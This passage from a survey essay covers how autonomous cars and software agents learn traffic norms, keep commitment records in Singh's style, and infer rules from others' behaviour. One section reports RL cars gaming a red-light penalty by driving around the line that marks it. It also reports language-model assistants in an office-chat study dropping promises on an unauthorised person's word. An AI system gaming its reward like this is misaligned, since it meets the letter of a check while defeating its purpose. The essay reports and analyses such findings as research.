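The policy's record in CARLA fits this picture. Its rates of stop-sign violations on the same three sets of routes were 0.73, 2.13 and 0.64. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations:

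| What happened | Share of the 117 violations |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle was there, or none that the car had to deal with | 62% |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car did not stop, and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

In 62% of the cases, the car broke the norm of stopping when it had no commitment to anyone. In another 24%, it kept its commitment to the other driver but stopped in the wrong place. It broke a commitment to another road user in only the remaining 14%.

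This may seem inconsistent with the 63 encounters, in which the side-road car usually went first. The other cars may explain the difference. CARLA's traffic follows fixed rules and may not slow down, while a copy of the policy will brake if it has to. A car that has practised only with copies of itself can learn to rely on the others braking. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other vehicles' cooperation among the policy's faults, and two of its collisions in CARLA happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop.

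The policy treated pedestrians similarly. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it yielded in 85%, mostly by driving behind them. It gave way much more reliably to a pedestrian it would otherwise hit than to one who only had a claim to cross.

The cars also exploited a gap in the one traffic rule in their reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. A person who understood the purpose of a red light would not consider this compliance.

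More precise rewards would help, but someone has to write them, and Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general way for a program to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line. This weakens the argument that learning saves the designer work. If a habit doesn't emerge by itself, the designer has to define the commitment well enough to reward it, which is much of the work of writing a law.

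### Conventions that people don't share

A habit that is perfectly reliable within one population can fail when its members meet agents from another. Suppose that in one population of cars the car on the left yields, and in another the car on the right does. Cars earn the full 3 points at every encounter within their own population. When a car from the first population meets one from the second, both wait if the first car is on the left, and both go if it is on the right. They fail every time they meet, and testing each car within its own population would not have revealed the problem.

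Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call the results of pure self-play "effective but alien driving conventions". They point out that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. *SPACeR* (2025) similarly warns that policies which maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

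One remedy is to add more terms to the reward until the driving looks right, as Gigaflow did. Cornelisse and colleagues used recordings of human drivers instead, and asked how few they could get away with. They first trained a small network to imitate the recordings. This network, the anchor, is a mediocre driver. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, while also charging it for straying from the anchor:

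total loss = self-play loss + λ × D(anchor, policy)

Training minimises this total. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets. Suppose the anchor would brake at a junction with probability 0.9. A policy that brakes there with probability 0.8 has a divergence of about 0.04, whereas one that brakes with probability 0.1 has a divergence of about 1.76. The policy can still depart from human habits where the gain is large enough, but where two conventions would work equally well, the penalty favours the human one.

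In the main test, Cornelisse and colleagues had each policy control one car among replays of recorded traffic. They also tested each policy among copies of itself.

| Human driving used | Collisions with copies of itself | At-fault collisions among human replays | Leaving the road among human replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
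| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions to a third, but the cars left the road about twice as often. Further recordings made no clear difference to the at-fault collision rate, since the last three rows are within each other's margins of error. An imitation-learning system with 52 days of recordings still caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios.

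The driving also became more realistic, with the score on a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic rising from 0.680 to 0.725. The cars with human data took 64 steps on average to finish a scenario, compared with 38 for the pure self-play cars. From watching videos, Cornelisse and colleagues report that the cars with human data kept larger gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections. They give no count of who yielded to whom, so it is unclear how the policy would perform in encounters like the 63 from Tartu.

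Replays are also limited as partners because recorded drivers can't react. They won't brake for a car that pushes in or accept an offer to go first. The test therefore shows that a policy can fit in around human driving, but not that people and the policy can rely on each other. On the 200 hardest interactive scenarios, the at-fault rate for the policies that used human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

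The thirty minutes of recordings contain no stated rules, so this is still learning by habit. But most of the people recorded had learned a traffic code before they were allowed to drive, so some of what the anchor passes on may come from written rules. Other researchers still use no human examples. *SHRED* (2026), for instance, trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own rewards and ways of moving.

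### When a sign matters to a learner

The experiments seem to conflict. Pal and colleagues' cars learned to obey traffic lights without being rewarded for it, while the Tartu cars ignored stop lines they could detect. One hypothesis that would reconcile these results is that a sign influences a learner only if the reward depends on the sign, or if the sign provides useful information that the learner can't otherwise observe.

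How much a car gains by checking a traffic light can depend on how well its sensors work. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a vehicle is approaching from the side half the time when the light is red and 2% of the time when it is green, and that the light is red half the time. If the car's sensors miss half of all approaching vehicles, there is about a 15% chance that one is coming when the road looks empty. Checking the light changes that estimate to 33% on red or 1% on green. If the sensors never miss anything, a road that looks empty is always empty, so the car gains nothing by checking the light.

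The Tartu cars were in the second position. They knew exactly where the other vehicle was and how fast it was moving, which was enough to avoid it. They could also base a convention about who goes first on differences in distance and speed, so they did not need the stop line. The cars of Pal and colleagues had poor sensors, crowded roads and no penalty. Gigaflow's cars had noisy observations and probably also a penalty, so their good record at stop signs is consistent with the hypothesis but does not help test it.

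A traffic light helps a car predict cross traffic only because other cars already respond to it. If none do, the expected cross traffic is the same on red and green, and no car can gain by being the first to respond. A population could therefore go on ignoring a light that would benefit everyone, simply because chance early in learning favoured a different cue. Poor eyesight would make the light more useful, but would not guarantee that the cars learned to use it.

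Other explanations are possible. The Tartu policy in the 63 encounters had trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500, and its network was about a tenth of the size. Unlike stop signs, traffic lights also give every direction a turn, which may make them worth following even for a car with perfect perception.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could train the same network on the same map for the same length of time under four conditions, combining perfect or noisy observation with a penalty or no penalty for failing to yield at a stop line. They would then run the 63 encounters with the stop lines visible and again with them hidden, and count how many outcomes changed. If the hypothesis is right, few outcomes should change with perfect observation and no penalty, and many should change in each of the other three conditions. If cars with noisy sensors and no penalty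 still ignored the lines, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, at least for stop signs.

The count should include changes in either direction. Without a penalty, cars might well learn to reverse the stop line's meaning, so that the car behind the line goes first, much as Pal's fast cars chose the right-hand lane. Each condition would need several training runs, because the direction could differ from run to run. Sisask and colleagues already plan to add hidden objects and sensor errors to their simulation, since a real car will face both, so they may run part of this experiment anyway.

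### Learning from other agents' reactions

In all these experiments, the designer set the rewards. On real roads, some rewards come from other drivers, who sound their horns, refuse to let someone in or call the police. From such sanctions, the side-road car could learn to wait, which it did not learn from self-play with copies that gave way. If the main-road car always brakes, pushing in earns 2 and waiting earns 1, so a learner will push in. Suppose a fraction p of drivers respond with a sanction that reduces the offender's reward by c. Pushing in then earns 2 − pc on average, and waiting earns more once pc is greater than 1. If one driver in four reacts, the reduction has to be greater than 4. The same update rule as before will lower the learner's estimate for pushing in, even if the learner doesn't know why other drivers are angry.

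Raphael Köster and colleagues studied this kind of learning in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their agents foraged for berries in a simulated landscape where one kind of berry was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, which made it hard for an agent to connect the harm with the berry. The researchers compared a world without rules to one in which eating the poisonous berry was taboo. Agents that broke the taboo got a mark that others could see, and others could punish them. Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when it was taboo, because punishment came sooner than illness.

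Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. The agents did better overall, even though the rule kept them off good food and got them punished for eating it. Köster and colleagues explain that the rule gave agents more practice at punishing, and that agents learned to comply only once others had learned to enforce. The simulation also rewarded agents for punishing those with a mark, so it doesn't show why agents would punish if doing so lowered their own reward.

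Eugene Vinitsky, Köster and other colleagues addressed part of that problem in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2023). In one of their games, berries grow faster when most of the field is planted in a single colour, but the agents prefer different colours. Each agent learns separately but can see every act of punishment in the group. It uses these to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would approve or disapprove of a given behaviour. The agent also gets an internal reward for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicts the group would disapprove of. Groups of these agents developed shared norms about what to plant and did better than ordinary learners.

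Unlike the Tartu cars, such an agent has a component that tracks what other drivers will tolerate, so it is no longer purely model-free. The rest of the agent uses that component's output immediately, which makes the output close to explicit by Kirsh's test of ready access. But the agent still cannot tell another agent what the norm is or ask to be excused from it.

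## Commitments as explicit records between agents

A car could make promises and ask to be released from them if it kept a record of who owes what to whom and exchanged messages about that record. Singh and Castelfranchi developed the foundations of this approach in the 1990s, and later researchers have used it to build programming tools, monitors and protocols.

### What the record contains

Singh writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), where debtor x owes creditor y the condition p within group G. At the stop sign, this gives

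C(side-road car, main-road car, road users, the main-road car gets through unhindered).

Whether p holds is a fact about the world, regardless of what the two agents believe. A commitment can still be about a belief if its condition mentions one. Singh points out that promising to make the sky green is different from promising to make it look green to the creditor.

Many promises depend on something else happening first, so later work uses a conditional form, C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor commits to bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, leave the group out of the notation for simplicity. They also stress that commitments need not be mutual. A merchant who commits to providing a coffee for $9 does not commit any customer to buying one.

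Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, treats the conditional form as basic. An unconditional commitment is one whose antecedent is always true. He also gives rules for reasoning about commitments, such as

C(r ∧ s, u) ∧ r → C(s, u).

Suppose a pharmacy commits to delivering medicine (u) if a customer shows a prescription (r) and pays (s). Once the customer shows the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to delivering the medicine if she pays.

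In his 1999 paper, Singh lists six operations on commitments. The last column applies them to a program that allots time slots at an intersection:

| Operation | Who can perform it | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Usually the debtor, by promising or taking on a role | The commitment begins | The program grants a car a slot |
| Discharge | The debtor, by bringing about the condition | The debtor has done what it owed | The car gets a clear path across |
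| Cancel | The debtor, if the group's policies allow it | The debtor revokes the commitment | The program withdraws the slot |
| Release | The creditor or the group | The debtor no longer owes anything | The car gives up its slot |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Another agent becomes the debtor | A backup program takes over |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | Another agent becomes the creditor | The slot passes to an ambulance |

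An agent can perform most of these operations by sending the right message, but it can't discharge a commitment to clear a path just by announcing that the path is clear.

The group's policies determine whether a debtor may cancel a commitment at will, only under certain conditions, or never. Singh analyses an "ought" as a commitment to the group itself that the debtor can never cancel. On this analysis, a driver who rolls through a stop sign on an empty road breaks a commitment, even though no other driver is its creditor.

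Researchers disagree about whether one agent can create a commitment for another. Telang and colleagues hold that it can't. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, agree for open systems but want designers to be able to allow it. Their example is a father who orders his son to do his homework. The order and the relationship commit the son whether or not he agrees, though he can still disobey. A police officer directing traffic has similar power over drivers. Castelfranchi also requires the creditor to accept the commitment, which Singh thinks is reasonable in some applications but not in others.

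The operations move a commitment through a life cycle:

- It is conditional when the debtor has made it but the antecedent is not yet true.
- It is detached once the antecedent is true, so that the debtor now has to deliver.
- It is satisfied once the consequent is true.
- It is violated if the debtor cancels it after it has detached, or if the consequent can then no longer come true.
- It is expired if the antecedent can no longer come true.
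- It is terminated if the creditor releases the debtor, or if the debtor cancels while it is still conditional.

A program can work out the state from a few recorded facts. Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, use rules such as these:

violated ← antecedent ∧ cancelled

terminated ← released ∨ (¬antecedent ∧ cancelled)

### A slot that the car cannot use

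Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, simulated an intersection that cars may enter only with a reservation. To request one, a car sends its arrival time, speed, size and other details to a program called the intersection manager. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise, it confirms the reservation.

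Dresner and Stone don't use the vocabulary of commitments, but a confirmed slot translates easily:

C(manager, car, the car arrives as agreed, the car gets a clear path across)

Suppose that a car books a slot and then gets stuck behind a slow lorry.

| Time | Event | State of the manager's commitment | What an onlooker could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car requests a slot starting at 10 s | Does not exist yet | Nobody owes the car a slot |
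| 1 s | The manager confirms the slot | Conditional | The manager owes the car a clear path if it arrives as agreed |
| 6 s | The car sends a Cancel message | Terminated | The manager owes nothing, and neither side has broken this commitment |
| 7 s | The manager acknowledges the message | Terminated | The manager has received the message and can give the tiles to another car |

Dresner and Stone call the car's message Cancel, but in Singh's terms it is a release, because the car is the creditor. The distinction affects who is to blame. The manager would violate its commitment if it withdrew the slot after the car had arrived as agreed.

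If the car had arrived as agreed, the manager's commitment would have become detached, and then satisfied once the car was across. If the car had neither arrived nor sent a message, the commitment would have expired when the slot began. If the car had arrived as agreed and found its path blocked, the manager would have violated the commitment, even if the obstacle was another car that had driven in without a slot. That second car would have violated its own commitment to stay out, and an observer with both records could trace the manager's failure to it.

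An onlooker can reach these conclusions by listening to the messages and watching the road. In Dresner and Stone's design, all communication between the cars and the manager goes through a single channel that an onlooker can monitor. The protocol is also designed so that a lost message causes only a delay. A car that doesn't receive a confirmation assumes it has no slot and asks again. If a Cancel message is lost, the tiles may stand empty for a few seconds.

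Dresner and Stone's cars cancel a reservation with the intersection manager when they detect that they can't keep it. This could be written as the commitment "if the car detects that it will be late, it tells the manager", but nobody outside the car can check when it detected this. A better commitment would be for the car to either use the slot or give it up before the slot begins, which anyone can check.

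Unused slots caused real trouble in the simulation. Cars at the back of a queue booked slots on the assumption that they would soon speed up, which stopped the car at the front from getting one. The cars behind it then couldn't use their slots either. Dresner and Stone had the manager estimate each car's distance from the intersection as

arrival speed × time left until arrival.

The manager treats a car due in 4 seconds at 15 metres per second as 60 metres away. After rejecting a car, it also rejects any car in the same lane that seems to be further back, until it grants a slot to a car in that lane at least as close as the rejected one. The distance estimate is rough, but it uses only data the cars have already sent.

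### Keeping clear until the other car has passed

The side-road car at a stop sign has to keep something true for a while, namely that it is not in the other car's way. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, call this a maintenance commitment and write it as S(x, y, l, m, d). If l holds, the debtor x will sustain m for the creditor y until d. For the two cars, this gives

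S(side-road car, main-road car, the main-road car is approaching, the side-road car is out of its way, the main-road car has passed).

Chesani and colleagues had already distinguished conditions the debtor must achieve within a period from conditions it must maintain throughout the period. For them, the debtor violates a maintenance commitment the first time the condition fails. Telang and colleagues allow the condition to fail and recover, so someone who has promised to keep a lawn green can let it turn brown and then revive it without violating the commitment.

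The stricter version seems better for cars, since reviving a lawn is easier than undoing a collision. However, under that version a car that edges forward would violate its commitment even if it backed up in plenty of time. The looser version makes a public record depend on the debtor's private forecast, because in the life cycle that Telang and colleagues give, a lapse becomes a violation when the debtor believes that the condition will stay false. A time limit, such as "out of the way again within one second", would avoid this.

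### Why meaning should be public

Designers of agent languages had mostly defined messages by what the sender believes and intends. Under that approach, a car that radios "I'll wait" has made a promise only if it intends to wait. Singh argues in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that this can't work in an open system, because nobody could look inside another party's agent to check whether it was using the language correctly. He adds that, with the theories then available, even someone who knew exactly how an agent works could not determine what it believes.

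Singh compares messages to bids at an auction. Raising your hand counts as a bid whether or not you meant to bid. Likewise, flashing your headlights could count as a release if road users treat it as one.

He doesn't discard beliefs and intentions entirely. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he holds that each message carries three claims, and turns each claim into a commitment. For a car that promises to wait, they look like this:

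| Claim | What the car commits to | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | It will wait | Yes, by watching |
| Subjective | It intends to wait | Not reliably, though contradictory messages may give it away |
| Practical | Its promises to wait come true | Partly, from its past behaviour |

The objective and practical claims are the ones that Singh wants designers to use when they build and test protocols.

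This is a strong argument about what a promise means, but the main-road car can't use it to decide whether to slow down. A car that doesn't intend to stop can send "I'll wait" as easily as any other. The record establishes who is at fault after a collision, but to avoid one, the main-road car has to predict whether the other car will stop, using evidence about that car's brakes, design or past conduct.

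### Checking commitments as events arrive

Chesani and colleagues built a monitor that keeps such records up to date. It uses the event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot devised for reasoning about how events change the world. Anything that can be true at one time and false at another is called a fluent. The central rule is

holds_at(P, T) ← initiates(E, P, T₀) ∧ T₀ < T ∧ ¬clipped(T₀, P, T).

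A fluent holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and nothing has ended it since. The monitor treats "this commitment is active" as a fluent. The designer specifies which events create a commitment and which bring about its condition, and the monitor applies these rules to each event as it arrives.

The car commits to use its slot or give it up before the slot begins. The confirmation at 1 second creates this commitment, with a deadline of 10 seconds. The Cancel message at 6 seconds fulfils the condition, so the monitor marks the commitment as satisfied. Without that message or the car's arrival, the monitor would mark the commitment as violated once it detected that 10 seconds had passed. Without a deadline, the car could never violate the commitment, because it would always have more time to fulfil it.

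Chesani and colleagues assume that no two events happen at the same instant. This simplifies the logic, but when cars arrive together, someone still has to decide which arrival to log first.

### From design to running program

A record could also be useful only to the agents' designers. *Implementing Commitment-Based Interactions* (Winikoff, 2007) is a good test case because it translates a set of commitments into working programs.

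Winikoff started from a commitment machine, a way of defining an interaction that Pınar Yolum and Singh had introduced. The designer lists what each party can do and how each action changes the facts and commitments, rather than fixing the order of messages. Winikoff's example is a sale called NetBill. A customer who accepts an offer commits to paying once the goods arrive. A merchant who sends the goods commits to providing a receipt once the customer pays. The parties can take many routes, and the merchant may even send the goods before the customer asks for them. They may stop whenever neither has an unconditional commitment outstanding.

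Software can work out every state that a commitment machine allows. NetBill has sixteen. An agent could therefore store sixteen numbered states and the moves between them, much like the hard-wired car's table, with no commitments at all. Winikoff instead kept the commitments among each agent's beliefs, and turned each action into a plan. In simplified form, the customer's plan for paying is

if the goods have arrived and I have not paid → record the payment and send it.

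The plan doesn't mention the customer's commitment to pay. Winikoff observes that commitments don't trigger actions directly. They mainly stop the parties from finishing while something is outstanding. Even that check seems redundant in his refined version of NetBill, because an agent proposes to finish only when the goods, payment and receipt have all gone through and nobody can still owe anything.

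So the designer needed commitments to write NetBill, but the agents could run it without them as long as nothing unforeseen happened. If the customer wanted to return the goods, or a third party had to decide who had defaulted, somebody would first have to translate a label like "state 12" back into commitments. An outside monitor could do that, but an agent that has to negotiate a change needs its own access to the commitments.

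Winikoff also proved that agents can often act without taking turns. If no action deletes a fact or a commitment, and no action requires something to be false, the order in which the agents act doesn't affect the final state. He relaxed this condition for states in which only one agent can act.

But releasing or cancelling a commitment deletes it, so the guarantee doesn't cover the flexibility that Singh values most. Suppose the main-road car radios "you go first" and then "no, wait", just as the side-road car radios "going now". The two cars may end up with different records of who has priority. Telang and colleagues avoid such races by assuming that agents communicate synchronously. Dresner and Stone have one manager allot every slot.

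### Why take-up was slow

Chesani and colleagues conceded that, after more than a decade of research, commitments were "yet to be seen at work in concrete applications". They attributed this to existing notations, which could not handle changing data and dealt poorly with time, and to a lack of adequate monitoring tools.

A car rental contract illustrates the first two. The fee depends on the type of car and the number of days, and the customer's secretary may pay it. If the car breaks down, the agency owes a replacement within two days, unless the customer reports the breakdown in the last two days of the rental. A notation that records only "the customer pays" and "the car works" omits how the fee is set, who may pay it, and when the agency owes a replacement.

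Records also have to distinguish between similar commitments. Meneguzzi and colleagues want a system to recognise that payments of $6 and $4 settle a debt of $10, but only if they belong to the same purchase. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) recommends deriving each commitment from the messages that created it, so that its details can't change later. A car that books slots all day also needs to keep its reservations distinct, and Dresner and Stone give each one its own identifier.

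Researchers have since filled many of these gaps. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) describes Cupid, a language whose compiler turns commitment definitions into database queries over recorded messages. Another tool, Azorus, lets agents look up the state of their commitments and act on it. Yet the toolsuite lists Cupid as a beta version and Azorus as an alpha. This slow progress suggests that missing features were not the only obstacle.

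Agents also need to agree on what their words mean. If one car takes "passed" to mean that the other car's front bumper has crossed the junction, and the other car takes it to mean the rear bumper, they can agree on a commitment and still collide. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) finds that current protocols for language-model agents often omit or simplify this layer of shared meaning. Each agent interprets terms such as "high-risk" for itself, so two agents may apply different definitions to the same facts.

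The relevant events must also be observable. Booking a slot is easy to record because it consists of messages. Yielding is harder to record, and the Tartu group found no general way for a program to determine whether a car had yielded at a stop line. Recording that a car "owes passage" doesn't solve that problem. A monitor with poor sensors could even make matters worse by recording a violation by a car that did nothing wrong.

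### Language-model agents

Commitment protocols have a new use now that people delegate work to language models, which can make promises in ordinary language. Several proposals concern agents that act for different organisations. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) notes that existing standards let agents find one another, use tools and authorise payments, and says the remaining challenge is to connect these to records that each party can verify independently as a deal changes. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) draws on the debtor-creditor model and distinguishes contracts that authorise an agent to act for one party from contracts between parties that are each accountable. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents delegate parts of their work, which produces a network of commitments.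 When a commitment ends, the agents close or release those that supported it.

Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, tested conditional commitments between pairs of agents in the computer game Minecraft. In one task, agent A knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them is supposed to make it. If it is B's job, they form two commitments:

C(A, B, true, B receives the planks)

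C(B, A, B receives the planks, B makes and delivers the table)

The system checks B's inventory to verify that the planks arrived. It logs the handover as an event, so A still gets credit after B has used up the planks. Zhu and colleagues check separately whether the agents kept their commitments and whether they completed the task, since two agents can keep their commitments and still fail the task if their plan was wrong.

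Zhu and colleagues found that small models trained to use a compact commitment language were as successful as models that used controlled free-form messages, and the median time to form a commitment fell by 68.2%. Most of that time saving disappeared when the researchers put the same information into a wordier structured format, so the speed came mainly from brevity rather than from using commitments. Commitments that covered several steps did help with unfamiliar types of task, where success rose from 91.3% to 98.1%.

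Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) directly tested Singh's rule about release in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* In a simulated office chat, an assistant promises a colleague, Alice, to do something later, such as booking a room once an agenda is final. Somebody then tries to call it off. Only Alice, anyone she has named to decide for her, and anyone the employer's policy authorises can release the assistant from its promise. Her manager can't do so by default. Wei and colleagues counted it as an error if the assistant carried out a promise after a valid release, or dropped one on the word of somebody with no right to release it.

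Without a stated policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled, typically after acknowledging her message. Larger models instead dropped the promise when an unauthorised colleague told them to. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%.

A record of who owes what can do harm if nobody updates it. Wei and colleagues then gave some models a record that listed each open promise and its creditor. The models became less likely to obey the wrong person, but three of the four became more likely to ignore a valid release. Gemma-4-12B's rate of that error rose from 53% to 74% because the model followed the record, which still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When they added the release to the record, the rate fell to 32%.

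In the last experiment, five models kept their own ledgers of promises. Some also received a paragraph explaining who may release a promise. The table gives the percentage of cases that each model handled correctly:

| Model | Neither | Ledger only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 33 | 44 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 39 | 63 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36 | 35 | 59 | 67 |
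| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| gpt-6-luna | 29 | 43 | 49 | 83 |

The ledger alone made little difference to most models' overall accuracy. They stopped carrying out promises that Alice had released, but they also recorded releases from people who had no right to give them, and then acted on those. Every model did better with both the ledger and the policy than with the policy alone, although the improvement exceeded the margins of error only for gpt-6-luna.

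Wei and colleagues left gpt-6.1-sol out of this experiment because it never carried out a promise after a valid release. With the policy but no ledger, it handled 81% of cases correctly, about the same as gpt-6-luna with both the policy and the ledger. The conversations were short and scripted, with a single promise to track, so a strong model could probably work out the promise's status by rereading the chat. An assistant with hundreds of open promises might still need a ledger.

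## Rules inferred from other agents' behaviour

A car might work out which rules other cars follow by watching them, then store those rules as symbols. It could then state its rules, which the trained cars in Tartu couldn't do with their habits, and nobody would have to write them for it, as somebody must for cars that keep commitment records. For example, once it had learned that cars on side roads wait, it could tell the next car that arrives.

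Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that infer norms from other agents' behaviour. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms and mostly comply with them while pursuing their own interests. It doesn't know what the norms are, but when another agent acts against its own interest, a norm is one possible explanation. Because the agent assumes the norms are shared, it can pool its observations of the whole population instead of working out what each member privately believes.

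### Norms inside a game

In a Markov game, several agents act at once. Their actions and the current state determine how likely each next state is, and each agent collects its own rewards. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add norms to this and call the result a norm-augmented Markov game. A norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has not.

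Each agent assigns a probability P(ν) to each possible norm and has a cost C(ν) for breaking it. It tries to maximise

reward − Σ P(ν) × C(ν) × ν(history),

where the sum runs over all the norms it considers possible. If a car thinks there is a 50% chance that a rule is in force, and breaking the rule would cost it 3, it counts a breach as costing 1.5.

The norms themselves have a fixed structure. A prohibition pairs a type of action with a result, and an agent breaks it by taking such an action and producing that result. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For cars, these might be

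prohibition: (enter the junction, a main-road car has to brake)

obligation: (an ambulance is behind, the car is out of its way, 5 seconds).

The obligation resembles a conditional commitment with a deadline, but it doesn't specify a creditor, so an agent that learns the obligation does not learn who could release the agent from it.

An agent normally plans for reward while avoiding prohibited results. When an obligation is triggered, the agent instead plans only to fulfil it without breaking a prohibition or wasting effort. If several obligations are open, it deals with them in the order they arose. An agent that is unsure of the norms can follow every norm whose probability is at least 0.95. It can also draw a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follow those for a few steps, then draw again.

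### Watching side-road cars wait

Suppose a newcomer parks near a stop sign and considers the rule "cars on the side road wait". The newcomer initially gives the rule a probability of 0.05, the figure Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used for every candidate norm. In this town, main-road cars brake if they have to, so going is worth 2 to a side-road driver and waiting is worth 1. If the rule is in force, breaking it subtracts 3, so going is worth −1.

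The newcomer doesn't expect drivers to choose perfectly. Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, it assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of the action's value:

P(wait, if there is no rule) = e¹ / (e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.27

P(wait, if there is a rule) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.88

A driver is therefore about 3.28 times more likely to wait if the rule exists than if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, each observed wait multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 3.28. The odds start at 0.05 to 0.95, or about 0.053.

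| Waits seen | Odds of the rule | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 6.06 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 0.95 |

After five waits, the newcomer reaches the threshold and starts waiting at the sign too. If the sixth driver rolls through, the probability drops to 0.76, because a driver would go only 12% of the time under the rule and 73% of the time without it. Two more waits bring it back above the threshold. The newcomer can thus learn a rule that people sometimes break, even if nobody punishes anyone.

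### Three hundred steps in an orchard

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their agents in a modified version of Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent simulations. Agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty. Coloured areas mark each agent's territory, and each agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

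In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three obligations. One obligation required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. A single learner watched them for 300 steps and updated its beliefs about 68 candidate norms. The researchers ran each condition 13 times.

The learner picked up most of the five norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that model-free methods need millions. But their learner's designers gave it a list of candidate rules that included the right ones, a good model of its surroundings and a full view of what everyone did. A model-free learner has none of these, so they account for much of the difference in steps.

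The learner also acquired many norms that nobody was following. The table shows its average results with five active norms. Recall is the share of active norms that the learner believed, and precision is the share of its believed norms that were active.

| Steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

By the end, the learner had found about four of the five norms but wrongly believed in roughly nine others. With just one active norm, precision fell to 0.06. Still, the group collected more reward with the five norms than without them, and fewer of its apple fields dried out. The cleaning obligations seem to have helped a lot, whereas rules against picking apples in sparse areas made little difference, perhaps because nobody got to eat the apples they saved.

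### False rules and forgotten duties

Some of the false norms came from accidental regularities. For instance, the learner sometimes concluded that moving is forbidden when the river is more than 55% dirty. Nobody broke this supposed rule, but only because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

The newcomer at the stop sign could make a similar mistake. If main-road cars never brake, going leads to a crash and is worth 0. Drivers then have a selfish reason to wait, so each wait is weaker evidence for a rule, and the newcomer needs 20 waits to reach the threshold instead of five. But its model predicts that drivers would still go 27% of the time without a rule, and real drivers are far more careful. It will soon see 20 waits in a row and conclude that there is a rule, even if every driver was just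 avoiding a crash.

Other false norms overlapped with true ones. The learner evaluates each norm as if it were the only one, because 68 norms can form 2⁶⁸ sets, or about 300 billion billion, which is too many to compare. Suppose the newcomer is also considering "cars facing north wait" and "cars wait in daylight", and all five waits it saw were by north-facing cars in daylight. All three rules reach 0.95, although any one of them would explain the waits. A learner that compared the rules jointly would divide the credit among them.

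The learner could also miss a real norm because agents found it hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples, but had to chase them to do so. Many cleaners went unpaid, so after 300 steps the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, though a person watching might have noticed that the farmers were trying to pay.

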